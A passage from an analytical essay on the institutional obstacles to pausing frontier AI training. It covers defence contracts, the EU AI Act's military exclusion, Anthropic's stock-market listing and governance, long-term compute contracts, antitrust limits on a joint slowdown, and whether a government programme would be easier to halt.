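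On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks. With that many suppliers, it could probably tolerate a training pause at one of them. It would have more reason to object to a pause at all of them, which would delay the better models it may be counting on. This is an inference, because the agreements cover the use of models and not their training.

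The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a wider exception. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that public or private organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's 2021 draft had excluded only military systems, and member states' governments pressed to add national security. Their intelligence and defence services may have encouraged them, but the formal demand came from political leaders.

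The EU AI Act sets no ceiling on training, so its defence exclusion does not preserve a right to train models during a pause. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. If the EU later added a ceiling but kept the exclusion, a developer might propose a large training run for defence. A military purpose would then protect work forbidden to civilians, the reverse of Plowshare. The word "exclusively" should prevent the developer from also selling the system to ordinary customers, but the developer's researchers would keep what they had learned.

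No defence or intelligence agency appears to have published a position on limiting frontier training itself. The clearest American signals come from the White House. According to Fudan University, an executive order of 2 June 2026 acknowledged that frontier models create national security risks but favoured voluntary partnerships over compulsory approval. UA.News reported that President Trump was sceptical when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In the nuclear cases, presidents who wanted a ban had to overcome opposition from the laboratories. An American agency that opposes limits on AI training has so far had little need to resist, because the president has not tried to impose any.

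### Investors and Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, but its shareholders have limited power over its decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A single special share gives its seven founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors.

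Public shareholders get one vote per share but cannot outvote the founders, so the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes them as having no voice in how the company is run. If they dislike a pause, they can sell their shares but cannot dismiss the people who ordered it.

Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the directors' wider duties might conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

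The prospectus had already disclosed the pretraining delay when investors placed their orders. They still asked for about $500 billion of shares, roughly eight times the amount on offer at the top of the initial price range, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026). A delay of a little over a month evidently did not deter them, though they might respond very differently to a delay of a year.

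The share price is weaker evidence that investors welcomed the delay. It rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay about the delay, WPXI reported. But Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the stock.

Investors could still influence a longer pause. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Without newer models, some customers would probably have kept buying older ones, but others could have gone to a rival. A falling share price would also hurt employees who own stock, so technical staff who demanded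 an end to a pause might be doing so partly as shareholders.

Anthropic employees who are not founders will also receive a class of shares that can vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Employees might therefore help decide the outcome if directors chosen by the trust ordered a pause that the founders opposed. But nobody has tested the arrangement, and employees who pledged their stock may be more sympathetic to a pause than their colleagues.

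### Long-term computing contracts

Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business performs. Yeni Şafak calculates that this equals almost 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, and says the total could nearly double if it included planned contracts and those Anthropic can cancel. Those contracts probably explain the figure of about $900 billion in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* warns that slow growth could leave the company short of cash and at risk of default, because revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models while many of the costs are fixed.

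Anthropic owes this rent whether or not it trains a model, so a pause costs less than these fixed costs might suggest. The cost of a pause is whatever the chips would otherwise have earned or produced. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available, or about $4.3 billion over six weeks. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic had reserved a quarter of this capacity for a training run that was delayed by six weeks. If the chips stood idle, it would pay about $1.1 billion for unused capacity. If it used them to serve customers who were waiting for capacity, it might lose very little.

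Long contracts encourage a company to keep its chips in use, which it can do during a training pause if demand for its existing models is high enough. The contracts would be a greater obstacle to a restriction on selling or using those models. The pressure to use the chips comes first from owners, lenders and finance staff, but a pretraining team can use it to support an alternative project by pointing out that the chips are already paid for.

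Companies may also be able to leave some commitments without paying the full amount. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) reported that either side could end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. At $3.1 billion a month, the notice period would cost about $9 billion, compared with a maximum of $120.5 billion for the whole agreement. Anthropic has since amended some of its agreements with SpaceX, so this clause may have changed. If it remains, SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with Anthropic, could also withdraw the chips.

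Suppliers have mixed interests in a pause. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, resells its models and competes with it. A pause at Anthropic might lower the value of Google's shares but help Google's own models, and it would not change the fixed rent. Google's investment alone is not enough to tell whether it would oppose a pause.

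### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

If companies would lose too much by pausing alone, they could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law complicates this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that courts might treat an agreed pause as a restriction on output under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits certain agreements between competitors.

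The paper applies this to a plan by the researchers Alaga and Schuett, under which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model failed. If each company decided for itself, even under public pressure, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. The risk would be greater if they signed a contract to tell each other about failed tests and then pause some research. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for refusing to pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 without an exemption.

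Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and said the president would set federal AI policy.

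OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI also asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal. These positions are compatible because sharing a safety method is different from agreeing to build less. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

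Several current and former enforcers think existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern and mentioned a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy covers technical information, such as signs of an attack, and does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether an agreed slowdown would need special protection.

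Smaller companies have their own reasons to object. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". A joint slowdown could protect the leaders' position, particularly if it also restricted companies trying to catch up, but it could help those companies if it applied only to the leaders.

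There is no sign that technical units are using antitrust law to block a slowdown. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to coordinate one. Executives could still use the law as an excuse, by supporting a joint pause in public while relying on lawyers to prevent it. One way to test their sincerity is to see whether they submit a specific plan to the Justice Department, which has a procedure for reviewing proposed business conduct. A law requiring every developer to pause would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

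### Would a government programme be easier to pause?

A government that ran all frontier training in its country could order one programme to stop. It would not have to persuade several boards or answer to shareholders, and its researchers could not move to a domestic rival. Barnett and Scher list the ability to apply safeguards centrally and to limit the spread of dangerous models as advantages of a US national project.

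They nevertheless rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in such a project, the same as for lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk of misuse lower but the risks of war and of entrenching a bad political order higher. These ratings are judgements by two researchers who favour an international halt. The researchers also assume that the project's purpose is to race other countries, so a government programme with a more cautious purpose might be safer.

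Ease of enforcement matters only if leaders want to pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each have an independent 80% chance of obeying a legal pause. The chance that all three obey is 0.8³, or about 51%. A single government programme might have a 90% chance of obeying. It would still be less likely to stop than the three companies if leaders were less than about 57% as likely to order it to pause as to impose a pause on the companies (0.51 ÷ 0.9). Leaders who saw the programme as a military necessity could easily be that reluctant.

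Central command makes it easier to carry out whatever leaders decide, whether that is to obey a restriction or to continue in secret. The United States has kept its weapons laboratories from carrying out nuclear explosions since 1992, under presidents of both parties. The Soviet government had at least as much authority over Biopreparat, its biological weapons program, and used it to break the Biological Weapons Convention.

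Outsiders would also find it harder to learn whether a government programme had really paused. Coxon could resign from Anthropic and criticise it publicly, whereas a government researcher who revealed classified work could go to prison. Amodei compares his proposed embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In a state programme, the government would supervise itself unless it admitted inspectors from the legislature or abroad.

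Companies would probably still influence the decision whether to halt training under a national programme. Most people who know how to train frontier models work for these companies, so a government would have reason to hire the companies as contractors. The president could order a halt, but he would still depend on the contractors to tell him how dangerous the next model was, how close foreign rivals were and how much readiness to preserve.
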